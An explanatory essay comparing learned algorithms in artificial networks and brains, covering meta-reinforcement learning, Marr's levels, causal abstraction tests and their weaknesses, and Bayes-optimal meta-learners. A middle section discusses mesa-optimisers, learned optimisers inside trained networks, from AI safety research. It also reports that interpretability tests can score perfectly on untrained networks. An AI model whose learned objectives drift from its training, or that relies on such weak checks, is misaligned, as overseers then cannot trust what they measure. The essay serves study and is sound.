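# Learned algorithms in artificial networks and animal brains

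## What the question asks and where it came from

A learned algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a system acquires through training or experience rather than from a programmer. Artificial neural networks are an obvious place to look for them, because engineers choose a network's layout and training method, and training determines the rest. Animal brains are another, since nobody programmed them. Machine learning and neuroscience therefore share the question of whether networks and brains come to run algorithms that a person could recognise and write down, and whether they ever run the same ones.

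Much of the recent interest goes back to an observation made in the mid-2010s at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. Researchers there used rewards to train networks on long series of related tasks. When they then froze the networks, so that training could no longer change them, and gave them new tasks of the same family, the networks kept learning. Matthew Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind, recalled in 2020 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episode *Matt Botvinick*) that the effect "seemed almost magical" at first. Several of the researchers were neuroscientists, and the arrangement reminded them of the brain, so they looked for it there.

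### Networks, learning and selection

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. Other neurons raise or lower its voltage, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse along its output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, junctions where the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron either more likely or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and experience can change those strengths. Most neuroscientists think brains store much of what they learn this way.

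An artificial neural network is a much simpler version of this. It consists of units, each with a number called its activity. To find a unit's activity, the computer multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into it by the strength of the connection, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The connection strengths are called the network's weights. Training changes the weights slowly, over thousands or millions of examples, while the activity changes with every new input.

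In a recurrent network some of the connections loop back. The activity $h_t$ at one moment then depends on the activity a moment earlier as well as on the new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are the weights and $f$ is the fixed function. Because of the loop, the activity can still carry a trace of something that happened twenty steps ago, even though no weight has changed. Neuroscientists call a similar kind of memory in animals working memory.

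The commonest way to set the weights is gradient descent. The programmer defines a loss, $L$, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. Calculus gives, for each weight $w$, the amount by which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the computer moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The rule does not specify what the units in the middle of the network should compute.

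Often nobody can supply the right answers needed to calculate an error, and reinforcement learning is designed for such cases. The learner acts, may receive a reward, and shifts towards actions that turned out better than it expected. Many versions depend on the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before. When the learner is a network, researchers usually convert these rewards and errors into gradient steps on its weights.

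Natural selection also shapes systems by their results. Organisms vary, they pass some of the variation on to their offspring, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. Gradient descent calculates which changes to a single network would help, whereas mutations arise regardless of their usefulness and selection works across a whole population. Selection also acts on genes, which guide the growth of a brain without fixing the strength of each synapse. Both selection and training shape the system from outside, so either can be called an "outer process".

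### Learning with the weights frozen

The DeepMind group first reported the effect in November 2016, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained recurrent networks on "two-armed bandits", a standard problem in which two buttons give rewards with different, unknown probabilities. Each episode lasted 100 presses and used a new pair of probabilities. At each press, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the number of the current press. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

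They scored it by regret, which is the expected reward lost by choosing the worse button, summed over the presses. By that measure the frozen networks did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two well-known methods people had designed for the puzzle, but worse than the Gittins index, which is provably optimal for it. The curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they show what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance. When the group removed the reward from the network's inputs as a control, performance fell to chance, which shows that the learning depended on that input.

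Because the weights were fixed, only the network's activity could store which button had given a reward. The researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow, reward-driven learning in the weights produces a second, much faster learning process in the activity.

A group at Berkeley and OpenAI deliberately built the same arrangement in the same month. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) explain that the network's weights encode the fast algorithm and its activity holds that algorithm's current state. With 10 buttons and 100 presses, their network collected 83.5 rewards on average, against 82.8 for an approximate version of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random pressing. With 50 buttons and 500 presses, it collected 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins approximation. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method directly,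 it caught up, so the network could run a better procedure than the one reinforcement learning had produced.

Botvinick said in the interview that meta-learning of this kind happens "spontaneously", and nobody did write the fast learning procedure itself. But Wang and colleagues chose tasks with a common structure and fed the last action and reward back into the network. They also presented the setup as a method, extended it from earlier work on recurrent networks that learned from correct answers, and cited work from as early as 1990 on networks that learned with fixed weights. Some specialists have since said that the appearance of a fast learning procedure should surprise no one.

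The search for a counterpart in the brain began with a few resemblances, which Botvinick listed in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview. The prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, is dense with looping connections and is important for working memory. Neuroscientists also already distinguished memory held in synapses from memory held in ongoing activity. The group reasoned that the prefrontal cortex might keep a running record of the animal's actions and rewards in its activity, and use the record to adjust what the animal does next. They proposed that this procedure came from the effects of dopamine, a chemical messenger whose bursts look like reward prediction errors. Over many tasks, dopamine would have changed the synapses in ways that shaped prefrontal activity into a learning procedure of its own. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) developed this into a theory and checked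 it against simulations of earlier experiments.

Researchers were comparing networks with brains before this work. Botvinick pointed out that since the 1980s they have trained networks on tasks also given to rats, monkeys or people, and then looked for units that respond as neurons do. They have repeatedly found such units. However, similar responses do not establish that the network and the brain use similar algorithms. Understanding why requires separating what a system computes from how it computes it.

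### What a system computes, and how

A child can add 47 and 38 by counting up from 47, one number at a time, and reach 85 after 38 steps. An older child adds by columns. 7 and 8 make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. The two methods give the same answer for any pair of whole numbers. They compute the same function, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs, by different algorithms.

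The two methods differ in their intermediate steps. Someone who counts passes through 48, 49 and 50, whereas someone who adds by columns never has those numbers in mind but briefly holds a carried 1. The working time also grows differently. Each extra digit in the second number makes counting take about ten times as long but adds only one column to the column method, so with nine-digit numbers counting takes hundreds of millions of steps and the column method takes nine. An observer could therefore tell the methods apart by timing them or seeing the intermediate results, but not from the answers alone.

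Column addition also needs numbers written in digits, while counting can be done with a heap of pebbles. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, include this need for a format in their definition of an algorithm as a set of steps that solves a problem by manipulating data within a particular format.

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the vision scientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can explain a machine or brain that processes information. His example was a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* explain level by level.

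| Level | What it describes | In the cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Problem (Marr's "computational" level) | What the system computes, and why | Addition and its rules, such as that adding zero changes nothing and that order does not matter |
| Algorithm | The steps, and the format of the data | Add the last digits first, and carry when a sum exceeds 9 |
| Implementation | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Wires and transistors |

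In a brain, the bottom row would hold neurons and synapses. Animals were part of the scheme from the start. Tomaso Poggio, who worked it out with Marr in the spring of 1976, traces it to an earlier paper on the fly's visual system that separated cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. Poggio says Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with the computation, meaning an account of the problem that the behaviour solves.

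In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio described four levels and called them "nearly independent". They held that the choice of algorithm depends on the available mechanisms as well as on the problem, which makes the cells relevant to finding the algorithm. How strongly the algorithm depends on the mechanisms matters a great deal for comparing brains with networks, because they solve similar problems with very different parts.

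Whittington and Dorrell argue that few biological details affect the brain's algorithm. They compare the brain to a computer, whose chips work only if the silicon has the right impurities. That requirement does not rule out any particular program, but a limit on memory does. They identify two limits in the brain that similarly restrict the algorithm. Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. If they are right, a network under the same few limits might well arrive at the brain's algorithm. They concede that their thesis is far from proven, because testing it requires knowing what a brain region computes and then working out how. In vision, for example, neuroscientists often do not know even what the task is.

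### Three claims about algorithms

People who write that a network or a brain "runs an algorithm" may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the system behaves as if it followed one. For example, a machine could store the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 and look up each answer. Within that range it would behave as if it added by columns, but it would not be adding, and it would have no answer to 100 + 1.

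A stronger claim is that the system carries out the steps internally. For column addition, some physical state would have to stand for the carried 1, and the rest of the process would have to use it. Correct answers, however many, cannot replace the evidence gained by changing that state. If an experimenter changed the 1 to a 0 while the machine was adding 47 and 38, it should answer 75 instead of 85.

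An even stronger claim is that the algorithm inside the network is itself a procedure for learning or searching. Column addition is neither, since it works no better on the thousandth sum than on the first. A network with frozen weights that tries two buttons and settles on the better one does improve with experience, which is why the 2016 results also attracted attention outside machine learning.

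Part of this last claim has its own term, "mesa-optimiser". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches among weights. When it produces a network that is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word it translates as "below". The paper uses the wider term "learned algorithm" for whatever training produces, whether or not it is an optimiser.

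Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends on a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but only its designer did any searching. They add that one can always credit a system with some objective that its behaviour fulfils, such as, for a bottle cap, the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Freezing the weights does not show whether a network meets this standard. The test shows that something in the activity improves the network's choices, but not which steps do so. For example, the rule "press the same button again if it gave a reward, otherwise switch" needs a memory of only one press and does better than chance, yet it compares no plans against any objective. The networks of 2016 did well enough to suggest something richer than this rule, but a richer way of learning from rewards still need not involve a search, so a network can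 learn in its activity without being a mesa-optimiser.

### Built in or acquired

For an animal, we also have to ask whether it inherited the algorithm or learned it. An orb-weaving spider that grows up alone still spins a recognisable web, so most of that procedure must come from its genes. A rat that knows which of two levers gives a reward learned this during its lifetime.

Comparisons between networks and brains tend to overlook differences in the outer process, the one that produces the learned algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their idea with evolution as the outer process. Evolution selects, roughly, for reproductive success. Most organisms, such as plants, only follow rules of thumb that selection has fixed, but human brains pursue goals of their own, and a person may decide to have no children. They warn in a footnote that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny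 and that they mean it mainly as an illustration. In the prefrontal theory of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, the outer process is instead dopamine acting on the synapses of one animal. So a network's training corresponds to millions of years of selection in the first comparison and to an animal's past experience in the second, and evidence for either comparison is not automatically evidence for both.

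The two histories can also combine. Veit and Browning (2024), in a commentary on using meta-learning to model human thought, ask why creatures would have evolved the ability to learn how to learn, and point out that animals also use heuristics to find their way about. An animal may have evolved a slow learning mechanism that then built a faster one from the animal's experience. Some fast procedures may equally have evolved directly, so that the animal has them before it learns anything.

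## When a physical system can be said to run an algorithm

The claim that a physical system carries out an algorithm's steps always rests on a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's. To find the carried 1 in an adding machine, for example, someone must first decide which physical state counts as the carried 1, and every other variable in the algorithm needs a counterpart too. Philosophers noticed decades ago that if any mapping is allowed, almost any object runs almost any program. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks have recently encountered a version of this problem that they can prove and measure.

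### The triviality argument

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that a system runs a program if its states can be paired with the program's states so that each step in the program matches a change in the system. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every second. If we label the first state "47", the next "48" and so on, the rock reaches the state labelled "85" after 38 seconds. By this standard it has added 47 and 38 by counting. With other labels, the same series of states would count as a game of chess.

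Putnam himself (in 1988) and John Searle (in 1992) made arguments of this kind famous. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out that these arguments succeed against theories that treat each state of the system as a single unit without parts and put few constraints on the mapping. If such a theory were right, "the brain runs this algorithm" would be true but uninformative, because the rock would run it too.

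David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the labels cover only what the rock happened to do, while a program also determines what would have happened under other conditions. If the second number had been 32, counting would have stopped at 79, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. Chalmers therefore required the mapping to hold for states the system never entered as well as those it did. He also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, with the same causal relations among them. Unlike the rock, an adding machine meets this standard.

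Conditions like these leave open how we may divide a system into parts, so they may not refute the triviality argument, although many people assumed they did. Trained networks are a good place to test whether this gap matters, because researchers can record every unit and set it to any value, which nobody can do in a brain.

### Copying a state from one run into another

Causal abstraction is the modern version of Chalmers's requirement. Geiger and colleagues begin with a causal model, which is a set of variables and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of others. Column addition and neural networks both fit this description. An intervention overrides one or more rules, usually by holding a variable at a fixed value, and leaves the rest unchanged.

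Suppose $L$ is the network and $H$ the algorithm. A translation $\tau$ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second translation $\omega$ turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The two have to satisfy

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that the translation covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. Both routes must end in the same state.

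Researchers usually test whether a system runs a particular algorithm with interchange interventions, which copy part of the system's internal state from one run into another.

1. Run the machine on 47 + 38. It answers 85, and along the way it carries a 1.
2. Run it on 41 + 32. It answers 73, and the carry is 0.
3. Run it on 47 + 38 again, but overwrite the part that is thought to hold the carry with the state which that part had in the second run.
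4. Check whether the machine now answers 75, as column addition does when the carry is 0.

The copied state comes from a real run, so the experimenter never puts that part into a state it could not reach by itself. However, the combination of parts may be new, which matters. After many such swaps, researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the system's output matched the algorithm's.

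### Exclusive-or worked by hand

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler logic gates. One uses an OR gate, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate, which gives 1 if both are. The answer is 1 when OR gives 1 and AND gives 0. Another way uses one gate that gives 1 if only the first input is 1, and a second gate that gives 1 if only the second input is 1. The answer is 1 when either gate gives 1.

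| Inputs | OR | AND | Only first | Only second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying a gate's value from one run into another can show which of the two methods a system uses. Take 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 0 as the input to copy from. Without any copying, both give the answer 1. If the system uses OR and AND, each gate has the same value in both runs, so copying either one changes nothing. If it uses "only first" and "only second", copying "only second" replaces a 1 with a 0. "Only first" is still 0 from the base run, so the answer drops to 0.

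Here is a small network to try this on. It has inputs $a$ and $b$ and two middle units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a-b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, b-a)$$

The network's output is $h_1 + h_2$, and we read any positive total as 1. On the base input, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1. If we copy $h_2$ from the other run, both units are 0 and the output is 0. If we copy $h_1$ instead, the total is 2, which we read as 1. Both results match what the "only first, only second" method requires. They rule out the OR-and-AND method if each gate must correspond to one unit.

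That proviso matters a lot, because even for a single unit we have to choose which levels of activity count as 1. Suppose a unit's activity is $a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, so its activity can be 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we draw the line between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we draw it between 1 and 2.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small enough to search by brute force, with two middle layers of three units each.

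The researchers first listed every sub-network, or "circuit", and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of the 85, they worked unit by unit and recorded every way of reading the units as logic gates that was consistent with the units feeding into them. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. This is an undercount, because they left out gates spread over several units. They also didn't count a reading as new if it only exchanged the labels 0 and 1.

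The reverse analysis started with candidate algorithms. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation and are at most three steps deep. Only two candidates were tested on this network, but both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The XOR network was not unusual. Méloux and colleagues trained others with two to five units in each middle layer. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks grew, and no network had exactly one.

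XOR is a very easy test, though. Apart from a little added noise, it has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 ways to pair a base run with a run to copy from, and many wrong explanations will pass. A richer task should exclude more of them, and the results partly support this. When the researchers trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it did not fall significantly further beyond four gates. They also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has been able to do a full count in a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toy models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it does.

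### Any algorithm in any network

In these searches a gate corresponded to particular units. Trained networks usually spread a variable across many units, so researchers often describe a layer's activity in new coordinates before looking for the algorithm. They convert the activity into those coordinates, swap the values of one or more coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. The conversion has to be reversible. The simplest kind is linear, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the units' activities, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

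Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the conversion can be any reversible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- No layer responds to two different inputs with the same activity.
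- In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-unit XOR network above, because both units are 0 for the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1. But Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost always satisfy the second assumption with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

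In the proof, when a real input can produce a state of activity, the conversion gives that state a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the whole state. Any variable of any algorithm can therefore be read off any coordinate. A swap mixes two codes into a hybrid that no real input produces. The conversion from hybrids back to activity is not yet defined, so the mathematician can choose, for each hybrid, a pattern of activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused patterns because activity varies continuously, while the hybrids are only countable.

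In a network that meets the assumptions, this freedom lets both methods for XOR get a perfect score. When we copied part of the run on 1, 0 into the run on 0, 1, one method required the answer 1 and the other required 0. One conversion can send this hybrid to activity that produces 1, and another can send it to activity that produces 0, because the designer of each conversion writes the required answers into it.

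A proof that such conversions exist does not show that anyone could find them in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They used Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from every stage of training. The models had to finish sentences such as "Ana and Ben went in, and Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Ana". The candidate algorithm records the order of the names in a single inner variable and uses it to pick the answer.

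A non-linear conversion achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so a network can get a perfect score on the standard test without having learned anything. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes a network that gets the answers right. The experiment is therefore separate evidence, and I think it is more damaging than the theorem.

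### Which mappings to allow

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear conversions. A unit in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum, so whatever a weighted sum can pick out is readily available to the rest of the network. Neuroscientists often impose the same restriction for similar reasons.

The restriction has had some success with a task that psychologists give to young children and chimpanzees, who see two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on this task and could not find groups of units that represented the two comparisons. They found both comparisons after rotating the coordinates of a layer, which is a linear conversion.

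Some small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols store information non-linearly. The direction of the activity encodes the symbol and its magnitude encodes the symbol's position, and no linear conversion separates the two. Geiger and colleagues report no known case in a large language model where an algorithm's variable is stored non-linearly, but that may partly be because most of the methods used assume linearity. Even a linear conversion may contribute something the network lacks, since Sutter and colleagues found that linear conversions sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

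Instead of banning complicated conversions, one can penalize them for their complexity. The largest Pythia model in the experiments began to master the names task only after about 3,000 steps of training. The most powerful conversion fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout, including before training. Simpler non-linear conversions reached a perfect fit only as training went on. The linear one came close only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. So training does change something real, and the complexity of the conversion needed is a sensible measure of it. Nobody has worked out how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. Researchers who train decoders to read information out of networks argued about the same trade-off for years without settling it.

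New inputs are a stricter test. Sutter and colleagues also trained the conversion on one set of names and tested it on another, and it scored low. It had evidently memorised facts about particular names, whereas an algorithm for tracking who gave what to whom should work for any name.

Another response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically, is to stop asking for a single correct explanation. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation of a network may be good enough if it lets us predict and control what the network does. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can settle which explanation is correct, since it would be odd to reject one for involving a single unit more than its rival.

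### Running an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues offer the fullest defence of causal abstraction, and they largely accept the theorem. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some permitted conversion. They argue that such a claim is still informative even if every conversion is permitted, because the mapping specifies exactly which changes to the system will have which effects, though it does not guarantee a good explanation.

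In their example, which uses the task with two pairs, a circuit compares the first pair but then works out the final answer from all four objects in a single step, without comparing the second pair separately. We can still recover the missing comparison from the first comparison and the final answer. A reversible conversion therefore turns this circuit into the one that makes both comparisons, so it implements that algorithm in the minimal sense. But we would have to rewire the circuit to change the result of the second comparison, because no part of it has a value we could overwrite to do so.

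Most people would say that this circuit doesn't really use the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation. We rarely want to account only for a fixed set of responses; we also want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after further learning. If a child passes the test with shapes and faces, and we credit her with the three-comparison algorithm, we should expect her to pass with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart, because the algorithm only needs to know whether two things match. If she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned. A contorted mapping that fits her past answers gives us no basis for predicting how she will do with the arrows. There is some evidence that simpler mappings can support such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear conversions located an algorithm's variables inside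 language models and helped to predict how the models would handle altered versions of a task, such as price comparisons in different currencies.

The same reasoning helps with imperfect scores, which are normal outside toy examples. If a network follows a simple algorithm except on a few inputs, we can always write a more complicated algorithm that reproduces the exceptions. The simple one may still explain more, particularly if the larger system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them. The simple algorithm also lets us say that the network made a mistake, such as representing two different faces as the same.

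I find most of this convincing, with one reservation. Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the contorted mappings were hard to learn in practice. In the main experiments on the two-pairs task, that was true for only one of the three algorithms tested, the one in which the network was supposed to keep a copy of the first object. For the other two, a non-linear conversion fit almost perfectly in every layer. The difficulty of learning contorted mappings therefore does little to rule them out, and we have to rely on prediction instead.

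Comparisons between networks and animals also require limits on how an algorithm can be mapped onto a physical system. If unrestricted mappings can fit any algorithm to any network, they can also fit the same algorithm to any two networks, even if one is trained and the other is not. Finding the same algorithm in a network and a brain is therefore informative only if both mappings obey the same limits.

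### Tests for a recognisable algorithm

These arguments suggest four tests, which are much more convincing together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws some related distinctions from the history of neuroscience, and these make the second and third tests more precise.

1. Use a simple mapping and fix its form in advance. The investigators should choose the algorithm and the permitted type of conversion, such as single units or weighted sums, before they see which combination scores best.
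2. Intervene, and predict the effect beforehand. Being able to decode a variable from a network's activity shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Switching a part off may show that the part matters, but not what it does, and in language models later parts can partly compensate for the loss. As Hu and colleagues argue, the hypothesis should specify what will change, where and when, and what will stay the same.
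3. Try new inputs. The mapping should still work on names, objects or situations that played no part in finding it. It is also worth repeating the search in networks trained from other random starting weights, although a failure there may only mean that networks can solve the task in more than one way.
4. Run the identical search on an untrained control. If it finds the algorithm in a network with random weights, the algorithm came from the mapping.

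## Why training and selection might be expected to produce algorithms

Gradient descent and natural selection favour systems that get good results, whether or not they get them by tidy steps. It is therefore not obvious that the tests above should ever find a recognisable algorithm, but theorists have given several reasons to expect one. Most of these reasons don't depend on looking inside a network or a brain.

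### When the best action depends on the past

A player facing two buttons with unknown chances of reward cannot see which is better. Only the earlier presses carry any evidence, and a player who ignored them would do no better than chance over many pairs of buttons. The general argument has three premises:

1. The best action depends on a fact that the agent cannot observe directly.
2. Earlier observations carry information about that fact.
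3. Training or selection has produced an agent that acts nearly as well as possible.

It follows that the agent's actions depend on its history, which a network with frozen weights has to carry in its activity.

This is hard to dispute, but it leaves the method open. Suppose a player has pressed one button four times and received three rewards. A Bayesian learner begins with a range of hypotheses about the button and shifts its confidence towards those that fit the results. If it starts out treating every chance of reward from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its estimate is

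$$\frac{\text{wins}+1}{\text{presses}+2} = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.667$$

A simpler learner might keep a running average. It starts at 0.5 and after each press moves its estimate $v$ halfway towards the result $r$, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

$$v \leftarrow v + 0.5\,(r - v)$$

| Results in order | Learner | After press 1 | After press 2 | After press 3 | After press 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
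| Win, win, win, loss | Bayesian | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Win, win, win, loss | Running average | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.469 |
| Loss, win, win, win | Bayesian | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| Loss, win, win, win | Running average | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.906 |

We can now add a second button that both learners know pays 60% of the time, and let each choose the button with the higher estimate. Both stay with the tested button if the loss came first, but only the Bayesian learner stays if it came last. Their total winnings over many games might be close, so we could not identify a player's rule from a good score, but we could from a habit of switching after one late loss. This habit is an error when the buttons' chances are fixed, though it would be sensible if they kept changing.

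Even perfect agreement in behaviour leaves the steps undetermined. The Bayesian learner can keep two tallies, or it can keep its estimate and the number $n$ of earlier presses, and update by

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{r - v}{n+3}$$

After every press, this gives exactly the same numbers as the tallies. The term $r - v$ is a reward prediction error, so finding prediction errors inside a system doesn't show that it departs from Bayesian learning. We would also have to check whether its step size shrinks as evidence accumulates.

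### The dispute over the 2016 networks

Some AI safety researchers read Botvinick's account of the frozen networks as evidence of mesa-optimisation. Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, objected that the result was basic theory. He argued that a network playing a bandit has to use its earlier rewards to choose its moves, just as a network playing the video game Pong has to use the position of the ball. Shah was willing to call this a learning algorithm, but thought it was almost no evidence that the weights encode a search.

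Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed that the finding was not new and that it gave no evidence about the networks' internal structure. But he thought the setup made learning in the activity necessary. Reinforcement learning can adjust the weights only after the network has acted, so if a good action requires learning first, the network has to do that learning in its activity.

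Updating the weights after every press, instead of at the end of the game, would probably achieve little in a game of only 100 presses, because gradient steps are small and general-purpose. A procedure shaped by one family of tasks can learn faster than the process that produced it because it can exploit what those tasks have in common.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a more specific account of what such networks learn. Its argument can be illustrated with a network trained to predict coin tosses. For each training sequence, the programmer picks a coin with a random bias, which the network isn't told. The network gives a probability for the next toss, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Among all the training sequences that begin with three heads and then a tail, two-thirds continue with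 a head. The network therefore gets the lowest average loss after that beginning by giving heads a probability of two-thirds, which is also the Bayesian answer. Nobody has to program Bayes's rule, because coins that are unlikely to produce three heads and then a tail are already rare among the sequences that begin that way.

The activity of a network that reaches the lowest possible loss must therefore contain a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to predicting the future. For the coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough. When Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on this task, its activity moved through a grid of states that closely resembled a chart of the two counts. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues later reported in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that trained networks and optimal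 Bayesian learners can approximately simulate each other on both prediction and bandit tasks.

These results count against the idea that such networks just repeat whatever was last rewarded, but they don't show which algorithm the networks use. An estimate with a press count summarizes the past as well as two tallies do, and Ortega and colleagues note that training doesn't force a network to find the smallest summary. Networks that start from different random weights can end up with different summaries. The argument also assumes that training finds the best solution, which they call "a very strong assumption", and it gives no guarantee for sequences longer than those in training.

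The training objective also affects which algorithm a network learns, even when the buttons and the network's memory are the same. If we train a network to imitate an expert who already knows which button is better, it learns Thompson sampling, which means choosing each button with the probability that it is the best one. If we train it to maximize total reward, it moves towards the best possible balance between exploration and immediate reward.

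Ortega and colleagues argue that an animal may not need a programmer to prepare a family of tasks for it. A learner with a finite number of memory states that watches one endless stream of observations must return to at least one of those states again and again. Each stretch between two visits to such a state resembles a separate task with its own hidden starting conditions, so training on the stream becomes training on a family of tasks. The drawback is that nobody controls what the learner acquires this way.

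### Agents that can reach many goals

A chess player who can win from many positions presumably knows how the pieces move. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this intuition into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, where each is the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to another given state.

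Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Someone gives the agent goals made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, sometimes with a choice between two sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

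$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if a transition happens half the time and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. With 1,001 sub-goals, the limit falls to 0.024.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever releases food 70% of the time, and the agent may aim either to get food at most $r$ times in ten pulls or to get it more than $r$ times. When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" succeeds with probability 0.65, so a perfect agent chooses that. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" is better, with probability 0.62. An observer who raises $r$ step by step and sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that the lever releases food about 70% of the time. Longer series of pulls give finer estimates, and an imperfect agent's switching point still gives an estimate, though a less precise one.

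The theorem improves on Conant and Ashby's "good regulator theorem", which people often cite for the claim that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's response to each state is fixed. That response could be the same in every state, so the controller need not model the system.

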